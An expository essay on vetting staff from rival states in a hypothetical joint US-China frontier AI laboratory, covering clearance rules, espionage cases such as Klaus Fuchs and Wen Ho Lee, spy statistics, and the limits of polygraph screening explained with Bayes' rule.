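# Vetting staff from rival authoritarian states in shared frontier research facilities

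## What vetting is and what a shared laboratory has to protect

In a laboratory funded by both the United States and Chinese governments, an American and a Chinese researcher might work on the same AI model before its release. This laboratory is hypothetical, but Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed merging a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Before either researcher starts, somebody has to decide whether to admit them, how much access to give them, and what evidence to rely on. Vetting is the checking that informs this decision. It covers a person's identity, history and ties, and continues for as long as they have access to the facility, its information or its technology.

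Every government and most large companies vet their staff. Vetting poses a unique problem at this laboratory because the Chinese researcher's government co-owns it and may also order or pressure her to leak what she learns there.

The states at issue are chiefly China and Russia, which US law on nuclear weapons sites groups with Iran and North Korea as "covered foreign nations". "Rival authoritarian" is a label that the United States and its allies apply to them. China sees the United States as the rival and has its own worries about staff. It would be sending some of its best researchers, with everything they know, to work among Americans who might report to US intelligence or persuade them to stay with a better job. The rules and statistics below come almost entirely from American and British institutions, so they describe the problem from one side.

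### Clearance, access approval and compartment

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. The US rules rest on *Executive Order 12968* (1995), amended in 2008. The original text, published in the *Federal Register*, limits eligibility to US citizens who have been investigated and whose personal history "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States", as well as honesty, discretion and freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means refusing. Even a cleared person may see a document only if whoever holds it finds that they have a "need-to-know", meaning that they require it for their work. The order also forbids agencies to grant clearances merely to make it easier for people to move about a controlled area.

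An access approval permits a foreign national to enter a site or use unclassified information or technology. The US national laboratories grant it under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which requires each request to name the information, the area, the reason and the dates. The approving official must judge whether the risks of that particular access are known and under control. The approval does not certify the visitor's loyalty or give access to classified files.

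Whether our researchers would need an access approval or a security clearance depends on whether the governments classify the work, which they have not yet decided. An unreleased AI model is ordinarily a company's unclassified trade secret, so an access approval might be enough for the Chinese researcher. If Washington classified the work, she would fall under the clearance rules, which would make it very hard for her to get access.

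A compartment is a part of a project open only to people whose task requires access. Compartments might let the Chinese researcher test the model's behaviour through a terminal without being able to copy the model, while her American colleague prepares training data without seeing her results. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international facility with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, where scientists would work in compartments under strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Compartments limit the damage one person can do when vetting fails, but they also prevent colleagues on the same model from talking freely about it.

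### Why a clearance presupposes citizenship and records

The citizenship rule is partly about allegiance. A government that asks for loyalty can hardly rely on the loyalty of someone who owes legal duties to a rival.

The other part is more practical, since an investigation needs records. Under Executive Order 12968, people with access to classified information must consent in advance to let investigators see certain records if warning signs such as unexplained wealth appear. These are their bank records, credit reports and any records of their foreign travel held by firms in the United States. The consent lasts as long as their access and for three years afterwards. This approach depends on the person having lived mostly among institutions that will answer an American investigator truthfully.

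The order does let an agency give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for one specific project, if there are compelling reasons. The information must be no more sensitive than what the US government would release to that person's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. An agency head can waive these limits, but only to serve substantial national security interests. Suppose the Chinese researcher left China four years ago. Chinese universities, employers and police hold the records for the other six years. An American investigator could ask for them, but the answer would come from the state whose influence over her the investigator is trying to measure. The laboratory also presumably needs her to see information that the US government would not release to China.

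Foreigners do see American secrets, but only after their governments reach an understanding with the United States. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) places foreign nationals' classified visits under international agreements or treaties. The 1995 order also allows US agencies to investigate a person inside the United States when a foreign government asks and the person consents. Such exchanges work when each government trusts the information the other provides.

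### Four routes to a leak

Staff in a joint laboratory can legitimately report some results to their own governments, because both governments pay for them. A leak is therefore a transfer beyond what the two governments have agreed to share. The Carnegie Mellon University slides *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) sort people who commit espionage from inside an organisation into volunteers, those recruited in place and those dispatched. For a shared laboratory, it helps to group them slightly differently, by what vetting could find on the day they are hired.

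A **planted agent** is someone an intelligence service picks or trains, who then applies for the job. Vetting before hiring has its best chance against this kind of threat, because the deception has already begun and may show up as a false degree, a gap in the employment history or an earlier post at a military institute. A competent service will try to send someone with a clean record. If the founding treaty lets each state fill a share of the posts, the service can openly put its agent on the state's official list.

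**The later recruit** joins in good faith but later betrays the laboratory because of money trouble, grievance, conviction or flattery. Vetting before hiring may reveal debts or a grudge, but it can't detect a betrayal that hasn't begun. Most known cases fit this pattern. NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, cites a 2013 study of insider cases in which 76% were "self-initiated" after the person had been hired and 6% were deliberate infiltration. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) examines Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Family or friends, rather than a foreign service, had recruited two-fifths of that second group.

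These numbers describe only people who were caught, and a well-prepared plant is probably the hardest kind to catch, so 6% may be too low. The British study also covered much more than spying. CPNI, which carried it out, defines an insider in *Reducing Insider Risk* as anyone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Herbig's subjects were all Americans, most of whom had no foreign government backing them when they were hired. Even with these limits, the studies show that a single check at the start comes too early in a large share of cases. Executive Order 12968 provides for periodic reinvestigation because a person's circumstances "may change dramatically over time".

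A **coerced employee** has no wish to leak anything, but an official visits her parents or lets her know that the post she hoped for at home depends on her being helpful. NPSA advises employers to consider whether staff could be "motivated or coerced through loyalty to family or country". Vetting before entry can identify possible sources of pressure, such as parents in Chengdu or a university job held open for her return, but not whether anyone will use them. Family ties also do little to distinguish between applicants, since nearly every researcher from China has family there, and a laboratory that refused all of them would have almost no Chinese staff.

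There is little historical evidence on how often foreign staff are coerced through their families. *The Changing Face*, a Federation of American Scientists note on an earlier Defense Department study, reports that external coercion played a diminishing role in spying by Americans. But most Americans' parents live beyond the reach of a foreign intelligence service, so the finding provides almost no evidence about people whose parents live within reach of one.

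**A researcher may go home** when her contract ends or her father falls ill, and take a job at a laboratory in Beijing. She copies no files and may break no law, but her new employer benefits from her knowledge of how the work is done. Vetting could not have detected this when she was hired, because she had not yet decided to leave. Security agencies still count such people as insiders. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* defines an insider as anyone who has, "or previously had", authorised access or knowledge. States also encourage such moves, and the Department of Energy says that many government-run talent programmes try to get scientists to move to the sponsoring country.

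Hausenloy and colleagues propose clauses that bar scientists from similar AI projects after they leave, and non-disclosure agreements backed by prison terms. These might work against someone who stays within reach of the laboratory's courts, but if that person has gone home, enforcement depends on their home state, which gains from the breach.

### What there is to lose

The most obvious asset is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. Goldstein and Salib point out that a model can be copied endlessly at no cost, and they take this as an argument for sharing, because the leader in an AI race could let the laggard catch up at once. Easy copying also helps thieves. But weights are files, far too large to memorise, and guards and engineers know how to protect files. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut sensitive systems off from outside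 networks and keep them on specialised encrypted hardware. Goldstein and Salib imagine one base model, from which the laboratory makes an American and a Chinese version. Both owners would then be entitled to the base weights, so the danger is that a third party gets them or that one side takes the other's version.

Staff remember research methods, including which training recipe worked, which ten failed, and why. No search at the exit will find this knowledge, and a person who goes home cannot leave it behind even if she wants to. It may also be more valuable than any single model, since it helps to build the next one. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of the laboratory learning to get the same ability out of a much smaller system. That technique could make the largest existing models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have research checked before other scientists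 see it, including scientists from member countries.

Plans are smaller and go out of date faster. An employee could reveal in a single phone call what the laboratory will train next, when it expects results, where its security is weak, or what one government has privately asked of it. If coerced, she could give away a good deal this way while persuading herself that she had handed over nothing important.

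The laboratory also has to protect the integrity of its work, which a saboteur can damage without taking anything out. He might corrupt training data, weaken a safeguard, or alter a test so that a dangerous model appears safe. Exit searches and encrypted disks do little to stop this. It helps to have a second person repeat the test, preferably one who answers to a different government. Clearance rules offer limited guidance here because they were written to prevent unauthorised disclosure. A joint laboratory would be unusually exposed to sabotage because both states would be relying on the same results.

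### Why mix the staff at all

Each government could avoid most of this by hiring only its own citizens. Proposals for shared laboratories give up that protection for two reasons.

One thing a shared laboratory has to protect is talent. Goldstein and Salib want their laboratory to be the best in the world, so it would have to recruit the strongest researchers from both countries with the highest pay and the most resources. They also expect mixing the two groups to be productive, because people who have solved different problems can trade ideas.

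The other is assurance. Two rivals could each promise to share their best models, but Goldstein and Salib ask what would stop one of them from secretly building a better model and handing over an inferior one. They propose a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else, so that a state with access to its products knows it is at the frontier. How sure the state can be depends on how much of the work it can see, and for that it relies on people it trusts, usually its own nationals. If the laboratory needed only talent, it could hire a brilliant emigrant who cut all ties with China twenty years ago, but that person would give Beijing no assurance.

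A person's tie to a home government therefore qualifies them to reassure that government, but vetting treats the same tie as a danger. Giving such people access to the weights, methods and plans means relying on the restraint of states that distrust one another, but without that access their governments cannot be sure that they are seeing the real work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may pose "a direct tradeoff with security", and suggest that many countries join the overall agreement while few take part in the most advanced research. Goldstein and Salib lean the other way, arguing that the spread of ideas from one side to the other is a benefit when rivals need to advance together.

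## Espionage cases in research laboratories

During the Second World War, the United States admitted a team of British scientists to the Manhattan Project, its secret programme to build the atomic bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the project's work to the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain were close allies, so shared vetting failed under about the easiest conditions it could face.

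### Klaus Fuchs and the British Mission

Fuchs was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933. He had been a Communist and anti-Nazi agitator in Germany, according to *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the National Archives' note on his file at the British security service MI5. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a Communist, but MI5 gave the warning little weight because it came from the Nazi authorities. The people who knew his history worked for a hostile state, and MI5 had good reason to distrust what they said about a refugee.

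Britain interned Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, as an enemy alien in 1940. Scientists protested that his skills were being wasted and won his release, according to Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. Rudolf Peierls, also a German-born physicist, wanted him at Birmingham for theoretical work on an atomic weapon, since most competent theorists already had war work. Peierls recalled "some difficulty about security clearance" and an instruction not to tell Fuchs what the work was about. He replied that Fuchs would be no use without knowing, and the officials gave way. From 1941 Fuchs had clearance for Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. He also became a British citizen. According to the National Archives, he volunteered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942.

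Fuchs falls somewhere between a planted agent and a later recruit. No intelligence service had sent him, but the convictions that led him to spy were years old when Peierls hired him. A more thorough check might have found them, but it might still not have kept him out, because Britain was short of theorists and the Soviet Union became an ally in June 1941.

According to *The British Mission*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the US Army had taken over the atomic bomb project by August 1942, its security rules had severely restricted the exchange of information with Britain, and the Americans probably thought Britain had little left to contribute. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation a year later, and Fuchs crossed the Atlantic with the British team at the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, did not have his own investigators vet the team. He accepted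 the British Supply Mission's assurance that British security had cleared every member before the journey.

In October 1947 a British official in Washington wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission requesting clearance for Klaus Fuchs, who was due to visit. The Commission granted it by letter sixteen days later. By then Fuchs had been working for the Soviets for about five years.

Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet couriers an account of how the Americans separated uranium by gaseous diffusion. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he handed over a description of the plutonium bomb. He later passed on early American thinking about the hydrogen bomb. Restricting staff to information about their own part of the project would have done little to limit this, because a theorist has to know how the parts of a weapon fit together. After returning to Britain, he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell,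 the national atomic research establishment, where he had access to most of the information he might want.

Klaus Fuchs was identified through Venona, a programme in which American analysts deciphered wartime Soviet cables that mentioned an agent code-named REST. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent, and had settled on Fuchs by 1949. They could not reveal the cables in court. MI5 opened Fuchs's mail and listened to his telephone calls from July 1949, but found nothing incriminating even though it already suspected him. The interrogator William Skardon had a reason to question him after Fuchs's father accepted a university post in communist East Germany, a potential security problem for a man in Fuchs's job. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and was arrested in February. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020) records that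 a court sentenced him to 14 years on 1 March.

The United States relied on a British check that it could not inspect. By accepting Britain's assurance, Groves repeated Britain's mistake on the American side, where nobody was responsible for checking again. This is a strong argument against treating a partner's clearance as final.

The Fuchs case is a weaker argument for each state doing all the vetting itself. Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist whom the Americans had cleared, also gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. A second investigation of Fuchs, by the Americans, would have offered another chance to catch him, but Hall's case suggests that it could easily have failed too.

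Britain wanted to vet Fuchs correctly, since his leak harmed Britain too. If Beijing cleared its own nationals for a joint laboratory, Washington would have to worry about both honest mistakes and Beijing knowingly clearing an agent. But Fuchs was spying for a third country. In a US-Chinese laboratory, both owners would want to keep out anyone working for Russia or a private buyer, and Chinese vetting of Chinese staff could be quite valuable there.

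### Wen Ho Lee and the missing warhead data

In March 1999 *The New York Times* suggested that massive leaks from Los Alamos had sped up China's nuclear programme, and that an unnamed Chinese-American scientist had made the leaks possible. Two days later, according to Democracy Now!, the laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee. The news site NNBW reported that Lee was a naturalised American born in Taiwan. The case against him had begun as an offshoot of an inquiry into Chinese espionage.

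In May 1999, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its findings, known as the Cox Report. The committee claimed that China had stolen secret design information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, one of the most modern in the arsenal. It concluded that the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own".

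China certainly had some classified details of the W-88 nuclear warhead, since they appeared in a document dated 1988 that a Chinese source gave the CIA in 1995. In an April 1999 damage assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons programme. But they could not determine how much China owed to spying and how much to published material, contact with foreign scientists or its own research. The 1988 document did not show who had leaked the details, and many offices and contractors outside Los Alamos had held the same data.

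In December 1999, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 felony counts related to copying and keeping nuclear weapons data. None accused him of giving anything to another country. He spent nine months in pretrial detention, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000, the government dropped 58 of the counts (O'Sullivan, 2000, *Wen Ho Lee Released*), and Lee pleaded guilty to the remaining one. In his *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000), he admitted that in 1994 he had used an unsecured computer to copy a national defence document onto a tape that he knew he was not allowed to have outside the laboratory's secure division.

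Judge James Parker sentenced Wen Ho Lee to 278 days, one day less than he had already served, and apologised for the "unfair manner" in which the executive branch had held him. He said senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation", according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. But he also told Lee that he had pleaded guilty to a serious crime and deserved punishment, according to the transcript in The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000). Salon (2000) reported that President Clinton called the affair "quite troubling", but his attorney general, Janet Reno, told reporters at the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing* (2000) that she felt very comfortable with the decisions.

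Lee's breach was real and potentially grave. In *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*, Freeh said the government had accepted the plea to find out what had happened to the design and source codes Lee had removed. *Jailed Scientist OKs Plea Agreement* (Benke, 2000) reported that seven tapes were missing. Nobody has publicly shown that the tapes reached a foreign state. If the dates are right, they also cannot explain the W-88 leak, because the Chinese document was six years older than the copying Lee admitted.

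The investigators started with a leak and a suspect, Lee, whose background seemed to fit it. When they searched his computer files, they found a serious violation unrelated to the leak. They could not have known how unusual it was without searching his colleagues' files just as thoroughly. The government also did not act consistently on its suspicion. A member of the House complained in the Congressional Record (2000) that he knew of nothing it had done to stop Lee from fleeing or passing on the tapes in the nine months between Lee's dismissal and the charges.

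After a leak at a joint laboratory, each government would probably suspect the other side's staff, and a case as weak as this one could end the partnership. Access logs that cover everybody and that both owners can read would help, since investigators could then compare a suspect's activity with that of close colleagues.

### The researchers who returned to China

Most people who take knowledge out of a laboratory do so by changing jobs. Strider Technologies' *The Los Alamos Club* (2022) identifies at least 162 scientists who worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 were postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. At least one of the permanent staff held a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy requires for access to its most sensitive nuclear information.

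Chinese state programmes recruited many of them. At least 59 won places in the Thousand Talents Program or its youth branch, which offered personal payments of about $77,500 to $155,000 plus larger research grants. Of the 113 postdocs and permanent staff, 90 joined a government talent programme. At least ten of the postdocs and visitors had come on Chinese state scholarships that contractually required them to return to China.

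Zhao Yusheng spent 18 years at Los Alamos and received at least 28 US government grants worth $19.8 million, including for research on warheads that penetrate deep into the earth. He sponsored at least 25 postdocs, of whom at least eight came from China and later returned. One of the returnees filed a Chinese national defence patent on similar technology and is now affiliated with the institution that develops China's nuclear weapons. Zhao left for a university in Shenzhen, where another Los Alamos alumnus, Chen Shiyi, was recruiting. Strider Technologies credits Chen with major contributions to Chinese work on hypersonic weapons.

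This may all have been legal, and according to its foreword, the study "does not suggest any illegal activities" by anyone it names. About nine in ten of the 162 had held temporary positions, which are supposed to end, and 162 people over 35 years is fewer than five a year. To judge whether that is many, we would need to know how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos and then stayed in the United States, strengthening American research. The high share in talent programmes is also less surprising given that these programmes are a normal way for Chinese universities to hire people from abroad.

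The company collects this kind of data and sells the results, as one of its representatives told Federal News Network, so it has a commercial interest in the alarm. Its marketing page, *Los Alamos to the PRC*, calls the same 162 people "a hidden network" and offers advice on protecting "your organization". Others have exaggerated the findings further. Fox News' *China recruited top scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory to aid military* (2022) reported that many of the 15 permanent staff had very high clearances, but the study supports this for only one.

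Even so, the study is the best public evidence on researchers who return home. For a joint AI laboratory, their return may be the most important of the four routes to a leak. Some of the returnees clearly helped Chinese weapons research. A joint laboratory would have to assume that its Chinese staff will one day work in China again. It could either limit what each person learns or accept that both owners will end up with the methods.

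### Two counts of American cases

Individual stories are a poor guide to how spies usually behave, so researchers have tried to count cases. Herbig's study covers 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. It uses a database kept by PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre on personnel security. The totals in the last column are sums across her three periods.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
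|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held no clearance | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Passed information before capture | 62 | 45 | 48 | 155 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 | 50 |
| Divided loyalties as a motive | 17 | 18 | 30 | 65 |

Two-thirds of these people held a clearance when they began to spy. That doesn't make clearances worthless, since people who hold them are the ones with access to secrets, and millions of Americans have held one without appearing on the list. Nobody knows how many would-be spies the clearance process rejected or deterred.

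A third of the 62 people without a clearance worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets. Others never handled classified material, which matters for an AI laboratory whose work might be unclassified. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor at the University of Tennessee, ran research for the US Air Force on plasma devices for drones. He insisted on including a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student, although the contract barred foreign nationals from the technology. Under US export law, letting the students work with the technology counted as exporting it, whatever they did later. Roth also emailed documents to contacts in China and took others there himself. A court sentenced him to four years in prison.

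Earlier research from the same database deals more directly with when people turn to spying. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) concludes that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to spy, and recommends spending more effort on existing staff. Fischer, in *Espionage*, describes a government project whose psychologists interviewed 30 convicted spies, mostly in prison. None had taken the job intending to spy. The interviewees had all agreed to talk, and a professional agent would have had good reason to refuse or lie, but the result agrees with the British finding that most insiders act on their own initiative after joining.

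Later checks did not do much better. At least six people in the 2002 study were already spying when they went through a security review and kept their clearances. Reports from colleagues led to some arrests, but other spies carried on because colleagues were reluctant to report them. This reluctance could be stronger in a mixed laboratory, where reporting a colleague from the rival state might start a diplomatic quarrel.

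Foreign ties appear often in these files. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies in the 2002 study, about four times their share of the US population. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies who had relatives or other attachments abroad, compared with 6% of those who had none. Recruiters seem to look for such ties, which is a reason to consider them in vetting. But these are percentages of spies, so they are of very little use in estimating the chance that a given person with relatives in China will become one.

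Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States and 12 had unknown origins. China was the most common foreign birthplace (184), followed by Mexico (172), Iran (84), Taiwan (41) and Russia (35).

Mexico's place near the top of the list shows how broad the category is. Many of the Mexicans had sold weapons to drug cartels and other criminals. This violates the Arms Export Control Act, and violations of that law make up about two-thirds of the offences against the government. Universities were the victims in only 0.3% of cases, or four or five in thirty years.

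Nowrasteh also calculates that about 1 in 13.1 million native-born Americans was identified as a spy each year, compared with 1 in 2.2 million foreign-born residents. For people born in China, the rate was about 1 in 404,000, which is over thirty times the native-born rate but still tiny. He also counts 276 people who spied for China. Only 184 of all the spies were born there, so at least 92 of those working for China were born elsewhere. Monitoring only Chinese-born laboratory staff would therefore have missed at least a third of them.

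Nowrasteh, who works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours open immigration, concludes that the danger does not justify a ban on immigration from China. The rates do not support a ban, but they do not justify complacency about a laboratory either. They are the number of known spies divided by the number of people born in China who live in the United States, including children, cooks and pensioners. Applied to a laboratory with 500 Chinese-born researchers, the rate would predict one spy in about 800 years. A security officer would not believe this estimate, because an intelligence service would target those 500 people.

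Both datasets are also ageing. Herbig's ends in 2015 and Nowrasteh's in 2019, so neither covers the later case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets.

### Who is missing from the files

Case records include only people who were caught. If American analysts had not read the Soviet cables, Fuchs might have stayed at Harwell undetected until he retired. Herbig and Wiskoff, researchers at PERSEREC, acknowledge that it is impossible to know how many spies were never identified, and that government files contain other cases that are still secret.

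The people missing from the list probably differ from those on it. Nowrasteh thinks that many of China's spies are scientists and engineers untrained in espionage who get caught because they make amateurish mistakes that a trained agent would tend to avoid. Some researchers also exclude the people most relevant to vetting. Taylor and Snow, who compiled a database of 139 Americans charged with spying, deliberately excluded moles and penetration agents. Herbig's database of American citizens includes Tai-Shen Kuo, a naturalised businessman who bought defence secrets for China, but not Yu Xin Kang, the Chinese citizen who carried his material to Beijing. Most of the staff whom a joint laboratory would need to vet are, like Kang, not American citizens.

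The counts also rise and fall with the government's willingness to prosecute. Publicly known cases tripled in the 1980s, which Herbig and Wiskoff attribute partly to new laws and a new policy of taking spies to court. When the Justice Department set up its China Initiative in 2018 to look for Chinese espionage, it could expect to find more cases even if espionage had not increased.

For these reasons, nobody can estimate from case files what share of a laboratory's foreign staff are agents. Investigators would have to test a random sample of staff, including people not under suspicion, with a method that reliably distinguishes spies from everyone else. No public study of this kind seems to exist, and the polygraph, which some US agencies use to screen for spies, is not accurate enough for one.

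## What screening tests can and cannot detect

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from the charts whether the person was lying, but an honest person who fears an accusation can produce much the same chart as a liar. After the Wen Ho Lee case, Congress wanted far more of these tests at the US national laboratories. The Department of Energy began planning in March 1999 to test about 800 employees, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming 2003), a report for Congress. Congress widened the programme to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the following year.

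The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence for the department to judge whether the polygraph could find spies. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), is probably still the most thorough public answer.

### The evidence on the polygraph

Most of the evidence on polygraph tests comes from laboratory experiments, in which some volunteers typically commit a mock crime and then lie about it. The National Research Council analysed 52 sets of results, covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. It scored each set on an accuracy index from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). The median was 0.86, so if you picked one liar and one truth-teller at random, the liar's chart would look more deceptive about 86% of the time. At cut-offs where roughly 10% of truthful people failed, the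 tests caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of the liars.

Only seven studies of real cases, covering 582 tests, were good enough to include. Their median accuracy index was 0.89, but it is hard to establish who was lying in real cases, so researchers often rely on confessions. Someone who fails a polygraph may face harder questioning and confess, while a liar who passes may go home and never enter the data. Some examiners also knew the evidence before they began. The Council therefore thought that both kinds of study overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding.

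Even so, it concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because there is no incident to ask about. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but an honest employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" could be unsure whether her "no" is true. A Chinese researcher in a joint laboratory would often have reason to be unsure, because she can properly report some results to Beijing.

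The Council also cited evidence that truthful people can react the way liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Both might apply to Chinese staff in a laboratory worried about Chinese spies. Under some laboratory conditions, liars have passed by deliberately altering their bodily responses, and an intelligence service has the money and motive to teach its agents to do this. The experiments may therefore understate both how many innocent Chinese researchers would fail and how many trained agents would pass.

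The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected from a polygraph. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail too. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The Council advised federal agencies not to rely on the polygraph for screening employees. It thought the test could deter some people and prompt others to admit violations, but these effects last only while people believe the test works.

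### Why most flags are wrong

The Council's example turns out so badly because spies are rare. Their share of the staff before any test is the base rate, and Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change it. In words, the probability that a person who fails is an agent equals the share of staff who are agents and fail, divided by the share of all staff who fail. In symbols, with A for "is an agent" and F for "fails the test":

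P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)]

Take a joint laboratory with 2,000 staff, 4 of whom are agents. Nobody knows the real number, so these inputs are only illustrative. Suppose the test flags 80% of agents and 16% of innocent people, as in the Council's more sensitive setting. The base rate is 4 in 2,000, or 0.002, so the rule gives:

(0.80 × 0.002) ÷ (0.80 × 0.002 + 0.16 × 0.998) ≈ 0.01

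The test flags about 3 agents and 319 innocent people, so about 1 flag in 100 is right. If there were 40 agents, the same test would flag 32 of them and about 314 innocent people. About 9 flags in 100 would then be right, but only because there are more agents to find.

The same rule has a shorter form that makes tests easier to compare. A failed test multiplies the odds that someone is an agent by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of agents who fail divided by the share of innocent people who fail. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 16%, or 5, so odds of 1 to 499 become about 1 to 100. That is useful information, but it is too weak to justify ending someone's career.

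The laboratory could test the 323 flagged people again. If the errors in the two tests were independent, about 3 agents and 51 innocent people would fail twice, so about 1 in 20 of those who failed twice would be an agent. But the errors would probably repeat, because an innocent person who was nervous in the first test will probably be nervous in the second, and an agent trained to beat the test will still have that training. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different methods, as doctors do, but found no serious research on doing so. It recommended that a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation.

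The Department of Energy ended general polygraph screening on 30 October 2006, when it stopped testing applicants and limited employee tests to cases with a specific reason (Cumming, 2007). The defence bill for fiscal 2026, which the Senate passed in December 2025, provides for polygraphs of suspects in the department's counterintelligence investigations, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper describes this as new, although Congress first required polygraphs at the department in 1999.

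Testing suspects makes much more statistical sense than testing everybody. If one suspect in five were guilty, again an illustrative number, about 56% of those who failed would be guilty and 44% innocent. The examiner could also ask about a particular file or meeting. But being under suspicion may make innocent people more likely to fail.

Newer experiments have not changed these conclusions much. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a polygraph examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones after a mock crime. The examiner had already excluded five other participants who seemed to be manipulating their responses, two of whom were innocent. Because the main comparison included only 17 innocent people, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 36%. Even if the observed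 accuracy held in the laboratory with 4 agents, only about 1 flag in 70 would be correct.

*Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* reports that some banks also screen applicants and sensitive staff with polygraphs, asking about gambling, bribery and fraud as well as leaks. These problems are presumably far more common than espionage, so a bank's flags could be correct more often than a research facility's even if its test were no more accurate. A bank's success at finding gamblers would therefore be weak evidence that polygraphs can find agents.

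### Background investigations when the home state holds the records

A background investigation checks facts rather than looking for signs of lying. In the United States it begins with a long questionnaire about where applicants have lived, studied and worked, their relatives and contacts abroad, and their debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with records from universities, employers, courts, police and credit agencies. They also interview referees and other people who knew the applicant at different times. The method works because these sources are independent. If an applicant invents a job, investigators may find out from the employer, tax records or a former neighbour.

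The Chinese researcher's home state can influence her referees as well as her records. Her old professor may know that she once worked on missile guidance, but he would take a serious risk by telling an American investigator. The investigator might collect a dozen documents that all agree but, in effect, come from a single source, the home state.

If Beijing would supply clean records for its agents and for innocent researchers alike, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and a clean record does not change the probability that a researcher is an agent. A damaging record is also hard to interpret, because a government might want to keep a scientist it considers disloyal out of a prestigious post. But an investigator cannot safely ignore a hostile government's warnings, since the German consul's warning about Fuchs was correct.

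Investigators can still check the part of her life that Beijing does not control. American institutions hold records of the four years since she left. Records of her publications, patents and co-authors are hard to erase because copies exist all over the world, and former colleagues who have emigrated can speak more freely than those still in China. US agencies can run an indices check, a search of their own intelligence and law-enforcement records. An interviewer can look for contradictions in her story, and another researcher can find out fairly quickly whether she knows her field. These checks might expose an invented history, but probably not a conversation with an intelligence officer that left no trace outside China.

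Vetting files are themselves valuable to spies. *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that two breaches of US government systems in 2015 compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million people. A joint laboratory's files would list its employees' debts, relatives and old mistakes, and either government's intelligence service could use them to choose whom to approach.

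### Checking people after they join

Most insiders in the British study turned only after joining, so a laboratory has to keep checking. The United States has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations of cleared staff with continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for new information about each person. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background investigations, decides whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. Its staff then gather the facts and decide whether the person should keep the clearance.

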